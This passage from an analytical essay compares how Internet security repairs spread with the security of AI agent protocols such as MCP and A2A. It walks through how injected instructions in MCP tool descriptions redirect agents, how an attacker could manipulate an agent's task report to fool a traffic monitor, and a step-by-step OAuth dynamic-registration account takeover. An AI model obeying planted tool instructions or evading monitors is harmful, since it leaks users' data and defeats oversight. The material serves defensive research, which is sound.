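Tran and colleagues argue that checking an agent's traffic from outside is consistent with the end-to-end argument, because a deceived agent can't reliably block its own leaks. But the check has to cover all the agent's traffic, since a single connection that avoids the sidecar would defeat it, just as the contractor's line bypassed the firewall at Davis-Besse. A company can arrange full coverage on its own network, but someone running an agent on a personal laptop probably can't.

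Fixed rules can keep an agent from contacting an unknown server, but not from sending too much information to an approved one. Tran and colleagues give the example of an agent sending medical information meant for a health app to a restaurant-booking service. They propose that the sidecar check the sender, recipient, task and type of information together, an approach based on the theory of contextual integrity. Even then, a rule against sending medical information to restaurants would keep the agent from mentioning a nut allergy, which the restaurant needs to know about.

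The context-aware component is meant to make such distinctions, but its decisions are less certain than those of fixed rules. It relies partly on the agent's own report of the task, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate that report to get a forbidden message approved. They present a design without test results, so it is unclear how often this would happen or how much legitimate work the sidecar would block.

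## Why some repairs spread and others stalled

After 1983 nobody could order the whole Internet to adopt a repair, so each one depended on separate decisions by thousands of operators. Technical quality mattered less than one might expect. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) compares protocols that spread with ones that failed, and concludes that a new protocol mainly has to meet a real need and benefit early adopters even if nobody else uses it. It also helps if the people who do the work are the ones who gain.

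### When adopting pays

Guérin (2014), in *Overcoming the Challenges of Network Technology Adoption*, describes the decision with a simple rule. A participant adopts when

*U* + *ex* > *c*

*U* is what the participant gains from adopting alone, *x* is the share of participants who have already adopted, *e* is the extra gain from adopting if everyone else has adopted, and *c* is the cost of adopting.

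Suppose that *U* varies evenly among mail operators from $0 to $40 a year and that *e* is $100. Each year, operators decide whether to adopt, keep or drop the repair. If the repair costs $30 a year, the quarter of operators with *U* above $30 adopt it in the first year. This raises the gain from adopting by $25 (0.25 × $100) for every operator, so those with *U* above $5, or 87.5% of the total, adopt it in the second year, and everyone does in the third.

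If the repair costs $60, no operator will adopt it first, because none gains more than $40 from adopting alone. Yet if all of them adopted it, even the one with the least to gain would be $40 a year better off. A temporary subsidy can solve this problem if it lasts long enough.

| Year | Cost $30 | Cost $60 | Cost $60, subsidy ends at 30% adoption | Cost $60, subsidy ends at 40% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
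| Start | 0% | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The repair spreads unaided once adoption passes a tipping point of one third. Below that, adopters drop out. Guérin also found that a small subsidy has to run for a long time, while a very large one costs more without speeding up adoption.

Port randomisation resembles the $30 repair, since it was easy to deploy and protected whoever installed it. Filtering forged source addresses has no tipping point. A network benefits from other networks' filters whether or not it filters its own traffic, so *e* is close to zero and wider adoption gives it no new reason to start filtering.

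SSH could spread one organisation at a time. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) points out that people mostly use it to reach their own organisation's servers. One administrator could move everybody over and get nearly the full benefit, even if no other organisation did the same. Experts criticised SSH for accepting an unknown server's key on the first connection, according to Thaler and Aboba, but users liked it because it left them little to set up.

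### Why signatures are harder to start

Authentication faces an additional obstacle to adoption, which Ozment and Schechter explain with email. If only 20% of legitimate messages are signed, a receiver who rejects unsigned mail loses the other 80%. The check is useful only once receivers can enforce it without losing too much legitimate mail, so the tipping point for adoption is higher than for other repairs.

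Trammell (2018), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, also blames base rates. Attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic, so most failed checks come from honest operators' mistakes, and a receiver that enforces the check mostly blocks legitimate traffic.

Ozment and Schechter suggested letting each domain announce, in DNS records protected by DNSSEC, that it always authenticates its messages. A receiver could then reject unsigned mail from that domain and still accept it from others. DMARC later did much the same without requiring DNSSEC.

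### How HTTPS became normal

Browsers have supported encrypted web pages since the mid-1990s. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 server certificates, while .com alone had 40 million domain names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000 and took some skill to install. Visa and MasterCard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which led shops and banks to adopt it. But blog owners had little to gain from HTTPS, and the requirement did not bring in enough sites for it to keep spreading on its own.

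The cost of HTTPS fell sharply in late 2015, when a non-profit certificate authority called Let's Encrypt began to issue free certificates. A program on the website's server proves that it controls the domain, for instance by publishing a value the authority chose. It then installs the certificate and renews it automatically. Hosting companies built this into their services, so many site owners got HTTPS without deciding anything. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, *Let's Encrypt*, 2019).

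Meanwhile, website owners came under more pressure to adopt HTTPS. In June 2015 the White House budget office told federal agencies to move all their public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser started to label every unencrypted page "Not secure", which made the site's owner look careless to visitors.

ISRG (2019), the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, reported that the share of page loads using HTTPS worldwide had grown from 39% to more than 80% in four years. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The free certificates and the pressure from browsers came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, and Let's Encrypt itself credited the combination (Infosecurity Magazine, *Let’s Encrypt Hits One Billion Certificate Milestone*). The federal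 order probably had little direct effect on the worldwide figures, because government sites receive only a small share of visits.

Progress then levelled off. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. Thousands of networks use the same private addresses, so no certificate authority can establish who owns one. Thompson and colleagues found that many of the public sites that still used HTTP could have switched fairly easily, but that nobody at those sites had paid attention to switching.

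In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that the old label appeared only after the browser had already exposed the user's data. Google could not use a stronger warning while much of the web was unencrypted, because it would have interrupted people constantly. The new warning became practical because almost all sites had adopted HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw it less than once a week.

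### Orders to agencies and terms for bulk senders

Email authentication also spread fastest where someone could require it. In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to publish a DMARC record and one year to set its policy to "reject".

Mellafe (2026), in *The Coverage Gap*, cites adherence of over 99% among American government bodies and calls a binding order to a defined group the best predictor of rapid uptake. In Chile, which had no such order, Mellafe found faulty email authentication at 766 of the 915 organisations that the government classes as vital. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Chilean group includes many private companies, but the difference is very large. Anyone can look up a DMARC record, so American agencies could not falsely claim to the department that they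 had complied, and other regulators could use the same check.

Mail providers have no legal authority over senders, but they can refuse to deliver their mail. In 2022 Gmail began requiring some form of authentication on all mail, and Kumaran reports that its users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC together. In May 2025 Microsoft introduced similar rules for domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com and its other consumer mail services. A company that depended on its newsletter had to edit a few DNS records or lose a large part of its readers.

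About 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Google later said that Gmail users were sent 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a 65% reduction, which implies a fall from about 408 billion to 143 billion.

The figures come from Google's own count of mail to its users. Google gave them to Forbes, and Valimail, which sells DMARC services, repeated them. They don't measure forgery, because a legitimate newsletter publisher who starts signing mail lowers the count just as much as a forger who gives up. And 265 billion messages is only about 18 days' worth of the unwanted mail that Gmail blocks, at nearly 15 billion messages a day.

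The rules also allow a DMARC policy of "none". Valimail says most email marketers chose that policy and did not request reports. They met the requirement, but a criminal could still forge email from their domains. The federal directive avoided this by requiring "reject".

### Postage paid in computing time

Better incentives can't help a repair that would fail even if everyone adopted it. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to use some computing time for each email. In Adam Back's later version, called hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, then hashes the result. It keeps changing the number until the hash begins with a required count of zeros. Finding such a number takes many attempts, but the receiver can check it with one calculation. Someone who writes a few emails a day would hardly notice the extra work, while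 a spammer sending millions would run out of computing time.

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, and set a limit for spammers in two ways.

1. **Spammers who buy their own computers.** A machine cost about $1 a day to run, and a spammer would want roughly another $1 in profit. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per message. At that price they would need to send 2,000 messages a day from each machine, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds (86,400 seconds in a day, divided by 2,000).
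2. **Spammers who use other people's computers.** The world's legitimate email came to about 25 billion messages a day. To cut spam to 1% of that, or 250 million, when spammers controlled a million infected machines, each machine could send no more than 250. Each puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds.

At 346 seconds per message, the average computer would need nearly six hours a day to send its 60 emails, and many senders are far above average. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British Internet provider and found that 0.6% to 1.6% of them, depending on the limit, sent more messages in a day than the puzzles would have allowed. When messages were counted by the hour, the puzzles would have held up 5% to 13% of customers, because people often switch on a computer and send their mail in a burst.

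For proof-of-work to stop spam, the gap between honest senders and spammers would have to be a factor of thousands, but it was only four to eight. Exempting trusted senders could widen the gap, but Laurie and Clayton expected a system with such exceptions to be complicated and fragile. A mandate from Google would not have changed the gap. The infected computers that sent the spam could also have done the required computation.

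### The price of a mandate

The successful mandates came from organisations that others could not do without. Anderson and Baqer, in *Reconciling Multiple Objectives*, argue that security protocols determine who can do what with whom, so changing them is a political act as well as a technical one. Mailing list operators, for example, bore much of the burden when large consumer mail systems adopted "reject" policies.

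According to Ozment and Schechter, whoever imposes a mandate must either pay for compliance or face resistance from those it harms. Google can largely avoid both, because a sender who resists loses access to Gmail's users. Most small organisations are exempt from the full set of rules because they fall below the threshold of 5,000 messages a day.

A browser maker has similar power over websites. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256, from 15 March 2027. The change is part of a move to cryptography that quantum computers can't break. Owners of affected sites have just over three months to get a new certificate, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning. No standards body could enforce such a deadline. The deadline may prove well judged,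 but one company set it for sites worldwide, and a mistake in such a rule would spread just as quickly.

The tradeoff looks good for HTTPS, since site owners got free certificates and their visitors got encryption. It is less clear that it was good for email, where the rules have given the largest providers more control over who can reach an inbox and many domains can still be forged.

### One company can protect every user

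A company that runs a language model on its own computers can retrain the model or add a check, and give every user the new version within days, without having to persuade thousands of operators to adopt it. In Guérin's rule, *x* then no longer matters, and the decision depends only on whether the developer's own gain exceeds its cost.

The developer may still decide against the repair. Suppose a defence makes an agent fail some ordinary tasks, which costs the developer $2 per user a year in lost subscriptions. The defence prevents an average of $5 of harm per user a year, but it saves the developer only $1 in lost business, because customers don't notice some of the harm and some falls on other people, such as contacts who receive phishing messages or clients whose files leak. The developer would lose $2 to save $1, so it leaves the defence out, even though including it would have a net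 benefit of $3 per user.

Buyers notice a loss of usefulness much sooner than a gain in security. They would see within a week that an agent protected by FIDES completes fewer tasks, but the benefit becomes visible only if somebody attacks and the user notices. The economist George Akerlof described the result in 1970. If buyers of second-hand cars can't tell good ones from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and owners of good cars stop offering them.

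Published test results can reduce this problem. Anthropic's detailed reports suggest that it expects some customers to care. But a buyer has to know how strong the attacks were, because a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks means little.

Early commercial success doesn't show that buyers are satisfied with the security. Thaler and Aboba found that security flaws rarely hold back a new protocol, because attackers become interested only once many people use it. A flawed protocol can still do well if engineers can revise it, as they did with the first version of SSH, but some early multiplayer games never recovered from cheating. Developers can revise a hosted model far more easily than a protocol.

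### Liability, insurance and rules for agents

Liability law could make developers pay for more of the harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence by the manufacturer. The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. An agent that deletes someone's family photographs could therefore lead to a claim under the directive, but one that leaks a company's files or pays a criminal's invoice probably could not.

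Insurers could also reward security by charging careful customers less. Some have instead prepared to exclude the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. A business whose policy includes such a clause bears the loss itself, which gives it a reason to ask about security. But an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to measure it, so the business gets no help from its insurer in judging which agent is safer.

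A government or a large company could instead refuse to buy agents that fail a security test, much as Gmail refuses mail that fails its checks. But the Internet's mandates relied on checks with a definite answer, such as whether a domain's DMARC policy is set to "reject" or whether a website offers HTTPS. An agent's resistance to injection depends on who is attacking and how many attempts they get. A fixed test would reward developers for training on the test, and passing it could mean as little as having a DMARC policy of "none". Rules about the software around the model would be easier to enforce, such as requiring approval before an agent pays a new recipient.

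Such rules would have to reach many more companies than the few that develop leading models. Wu and colleagues notified vendors of a problem with the vendors' email agents, and only about a third acknowledged it. When a developer retrains a hosted model, the applications that use it benefit, but their agents keep whatever permissions the application developers gave them.

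## Security added to agent protocols after release

A company can retrain its own model for every customer at once, but most of the tools its agents call belong to other organisations. Agents reach those tools through shared protocols, where a fix again depends on thousands of separate decisions to adopt it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects models to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one company's agent hand part of a job to another company's agent.

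Before MCP, developers had to write a connector for each pairing of application and tool. Ten applications and 100 tools could need 1,000 connectors. With a common format, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110. That saving explains much of MCP's growth. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) 15 months after the launch, and note that the Internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads of the official development kits a month, four times the number at the start of the year.

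### One tool call

The announcement of the current specification, published by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project on 28 July, includes an example in which an application looks up otters with a tool named `search`. The part of the application that talks to the server is the client. A call of this kind goes through five steps:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, the arguments the tool accepts and some optional hints, such as whether it only reads data. The client takes all of this on trust, since it can't see the code behind the tool.
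2. The client puts the descriptions in the context window with the user's request. The model relies on them to choose a tool and write the arguments.
3. The client may ask the user to confirm. The launch specification from the Model Context Protocol (2024) project recommended that a person be able to refuse any call, and the current one still only recommends it.
4. The client sends the call, along with its own name and version. The server can check an access token if it requires one, but it takes the client's name on trust, and it assumes that the user wants the call.
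5. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which goes into the context window. The client takes on trust that the tool did what its description promised.

An attacker who runs or breaks into a server can write instructions into a tool description in step 1. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) traces such a description from the server through the client, which stores it without validation, to the model. The model reads the description even if it never calls that tool, and may then add private data to a tool's arguments or take another action the user didn't ask for. Developers can tell a model to ignore instructions in an email, but a tool description is meant to instruct the model, so telling the model to ignore all instructions in it would make the tool useless.

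A server can hint that a tool is read-only when the tool actually deletes files, so the specification requires clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. The Model Context Protocol project's maintainers (2026) add in a March post on tool annotations that hints don't help a model resist injected instructions. They see more promise in hints from trusted servers. One proposed hint would mark tools that return outside content, so that the client could require more approvals after the agent had used such a tool, much as FIDES restricts an agent that has read untrusted text.

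A tool can also become malicious after people have come to rely on it. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that behaved normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. The attacker did not need to deceive the model, which used the tool as intended.

### Authorisation arrives after the launch

The first MCP specification did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, since developers mostly ran servers on their own machines. The March 2025 version added a framework based on OAuth, the standard for delegating access. Bucknall and colleagues call the framework optional, but *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it mandatory for HTTP-based authentication. The two descriptions are consistent if operators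 could omit authorisation but had to use OAuth when adding it to a remote server.

With OAuth, the user logs in at the service, which sends the browser back to the client's return address with a one-time code. The client exchanges the code for an access token. The service therefore needs to know which return address belongs to which client. Developers usually register this by hand, but MCP has too many clients for that, so the March version recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client registers itself automatically. If the service accepts any address from anyone, an attacker can exploit it as follows:

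1. The attacker registers a client with a return address they control.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the service's real login page.
3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The service sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to the victim's account.

Zhou and colleagues found flaws in dynamic registration on 115 of the 119 servers they tested (96.6%). Fewer than half of the 2,428 OAuth servers in their survey supported dynamic registration, and all 119 came from that group. They also had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls, so the sample probably leans towards less secure servers. The figure is strong evidence that operators struggled to implement dynamic registration safely, but it isn't a failure rate for MCP servers in general.

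The wider survey covered 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one meant for internal use exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

In July 2025, *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed identifying each client by a web address that holds its details. An attacker can't change the details at another company's address without controlling that company's website, much as a spammer can't publish a DKIM key under a bank's domain. The November 2025 specification adopted the method and kept dynamic registration as a fallback.

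That fallback still allows the attack. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) specifies which method clients should try first, but in this attack the attacker is the one registering and will choose the old method wherever a service still accepts it. Users are not protected by moving their own clients to the new method. Only the service can prevent the attack, either by restricting the addresses it accepts or by turning off dynamic registration, which would cut off clients that still need it.

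The project's July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration, though it still works. That version also requires clients to check which login service sent a response, if the response identifies the service, and forbids them to reuse one service's credentials at another.

### The dispute over local servers

An MCP client can also start a server on the user's computer and exchange messages with it through the server's standard input and output, a method called stdio. The client reads a command from a configuration file, and the official development kits pass it to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. Anyone who can change the file can therefore run any program the user could run.

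In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported this as a flaw in the protocol. According to OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and placed a harmless test entry in nine of 11 MCP directories. In the code editor Windsurf, planted text could trigger a command without any action by the user. OX wanted the kits to start only servers described in a verified manifest, or run only commands on an approved list, so that every product built on the kits would inherit the protection.

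Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour expected. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, it said this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the file. An updated security policy then made clear that developers are responsible for what their applications pass to stdio. According to the Model Context Protocol project's policy, a malicious local server can already run any code once someone has started it, and the transport "is not a sandbox". OX replied that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover and fix the same problem.

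In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026), Ben Hirschberg of the rival security company ARMO sided mostly with Anthropic. He accepts that the affected products had real bugs but lists about two dozen common programming tools that also run commands from configuration files. Those tools were designed on the assumption that a person reviews the file first. That assumption fails with an agent, because planted text can make it edit the file.

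Anthropic's defence therefore holds only if the application asks the user and the user reads the question, and according to OX, Windsurf did not ask. But OX's approved list would be weaker than it sounds, because one of the flaws OX reported was a way around such a list, using a permitted program that downloads and runs other programs.

Hirschberg prefers the method used by direnv, a tool that stores a hash of each file the user approves and requires approval again if the file changes. MCP clients could adopt this method without any work by server authors. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a manifest would break startup for every existing local server until its author published one. Neither measure would stop a user from approving a malicious change.

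### Flaws in the A2A specification

In A2A, an agent lists its identity, skills and login requirements in a document called an Agent Card. Another agent fetches the card, logs in and sends a task. The agent that receives the task may ask for more information before it returns a result. The agents don't see each other's reasoning or tools, which lets competing companies cooperate, but the agent that sent the task can't check how the other did the work.

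*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification in September. The researchers used a language model to turn the text into 929 structured statements, then combined these into a map of 37 states an exchange can be in and 76 transitions between them. Their system searched the map for sequences of permitted steps that break one of A2A's stated security goals, and checked whether any rule in the specification would block each sequence. The attacker had to obey every rule, and the researchers assumed that everyone had switched on all the optional protections, including signed Agent Cards.

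The analysis produced 11 confirmed flaws. About a quarter of the system's candidates failed expert review. Claude Opus 4.6, given the specification without the map, proposed nine attacks, and all nine broke some rule it had overlooked. Three of the confirmed flaws give an idea of the range:

- A conversation has an identifier but no owner, so one authenticated client can add tasks to another client's conversation and read what has accumulated there.
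- Each agent authenticates only to the next one in a chain. An intermediary can collect the credentials that pass through it, because agents further along can't tell who made the original request.
- An agent describes its own skills and nobody verifies them. A dishonest agent can claim to review contracts, receive confidential ones and return invented results.

Signing the card doesn't help with the third flaw, just as passing DMARC doesn't stop a spammer from sending spam. Lotfi and colleagues studied the specification, not particular products, so a careful developer may already have added checks that A2A leaves out. They reported the first two flaws to A2A's steering committee, which was working with them on changes when they published.

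### Does the debt grow with adoption?

Bucknall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that agent protocols risk building up a security debt like the Internet's. Each new server adds another party that must change when the protocol does, and a safer version must compete with an insecure one that already works. They argue that retrofitting security to agent protocols could be at least as hard as it was for the Internet. Their main examples of the need for compatibility slowing a repair are dynamic registration and the stdio dispute.

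They argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, but they have not measured one and call for studies to find out whether there is one. They also consider authentication necessary but probably insufficient, because a server that has proved its identity can still send a poisoned description, and whether the model follows it depends on the model.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) measures how often agents called a malicious tool in WebMCP, a related system through which web pages offer tools to agents. Two attacks on the way pages register tools succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and averaged 94% and 100% respectively on three newer models. Attacks that relied on a tool's description averaged between 0% and 59% on the newer models, depending on the wording, and most were less effective than on the older models. The results suggest that better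 models may help against description attacks, but that waiting for them is a poor plan for flaws in registration.

Bucknall and colleagues draw on the history of HTTPS adoption to suggest free tools that scan servers automatically, development kits that warn about unverified servers, and large customers that insist on certification. But the specification would first have to define a verified server. MCP's official registry opened without code scanning or countermeasures against poisoned descriptions, which were left for later.

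### Whether MCP can still change cheaply

The July 2026 release suggests that treating the Internet's experience as a minimum is too pessimistic. The project removed the opening handshake and the sessions that every earlier version relied on, and four official development kits supported the new version on the day it came out. TCP has had no comparable change since 1983. However, developers had asked for this change because it made their servers easier to run at scale, and fewer of them will voluntarily adopt a security fix that only adds work.

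The project has also become more cautious about breaking changes. Previously, it had no formal policy on removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that has overseen MCP since December 2025. In its list of changes, the project now promises at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Dynamic registration can therefore be removed from the specification no earlier than 28 July 2027, about 20 months after its replacement arrived. Operators may keep it running even after that.

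Twenty months is still short compared with the two decades HTTPS took, and two lead maintainers with lifetime appointments have the final say over MCP. The foundation's eight top-tier members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Bucknall and colleagues worry that this group is not accountable to anyone outside it and could block a security measure that hurts its members' businesses. Concentrated control would also let the group act quickly. If the companies' own assistants refused to connect to services that still accept unrestricted registration, operators would have a reason to restrict it, just as bulk senders had a reason to comply once Gmail set its requirements.

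How hard a repair is therefore depends on who has to make it. Repairs inside the main clients and development kits, such as asking the user for approval again when a configuration file or tool description changes, are still easy. Any repair that needs action from tens of thousands of server operators is already hard, and another year of growth at the present rate would make it harder. A2A may be easier to repair, since its maintainers are still discussing the flaws in its first full version.
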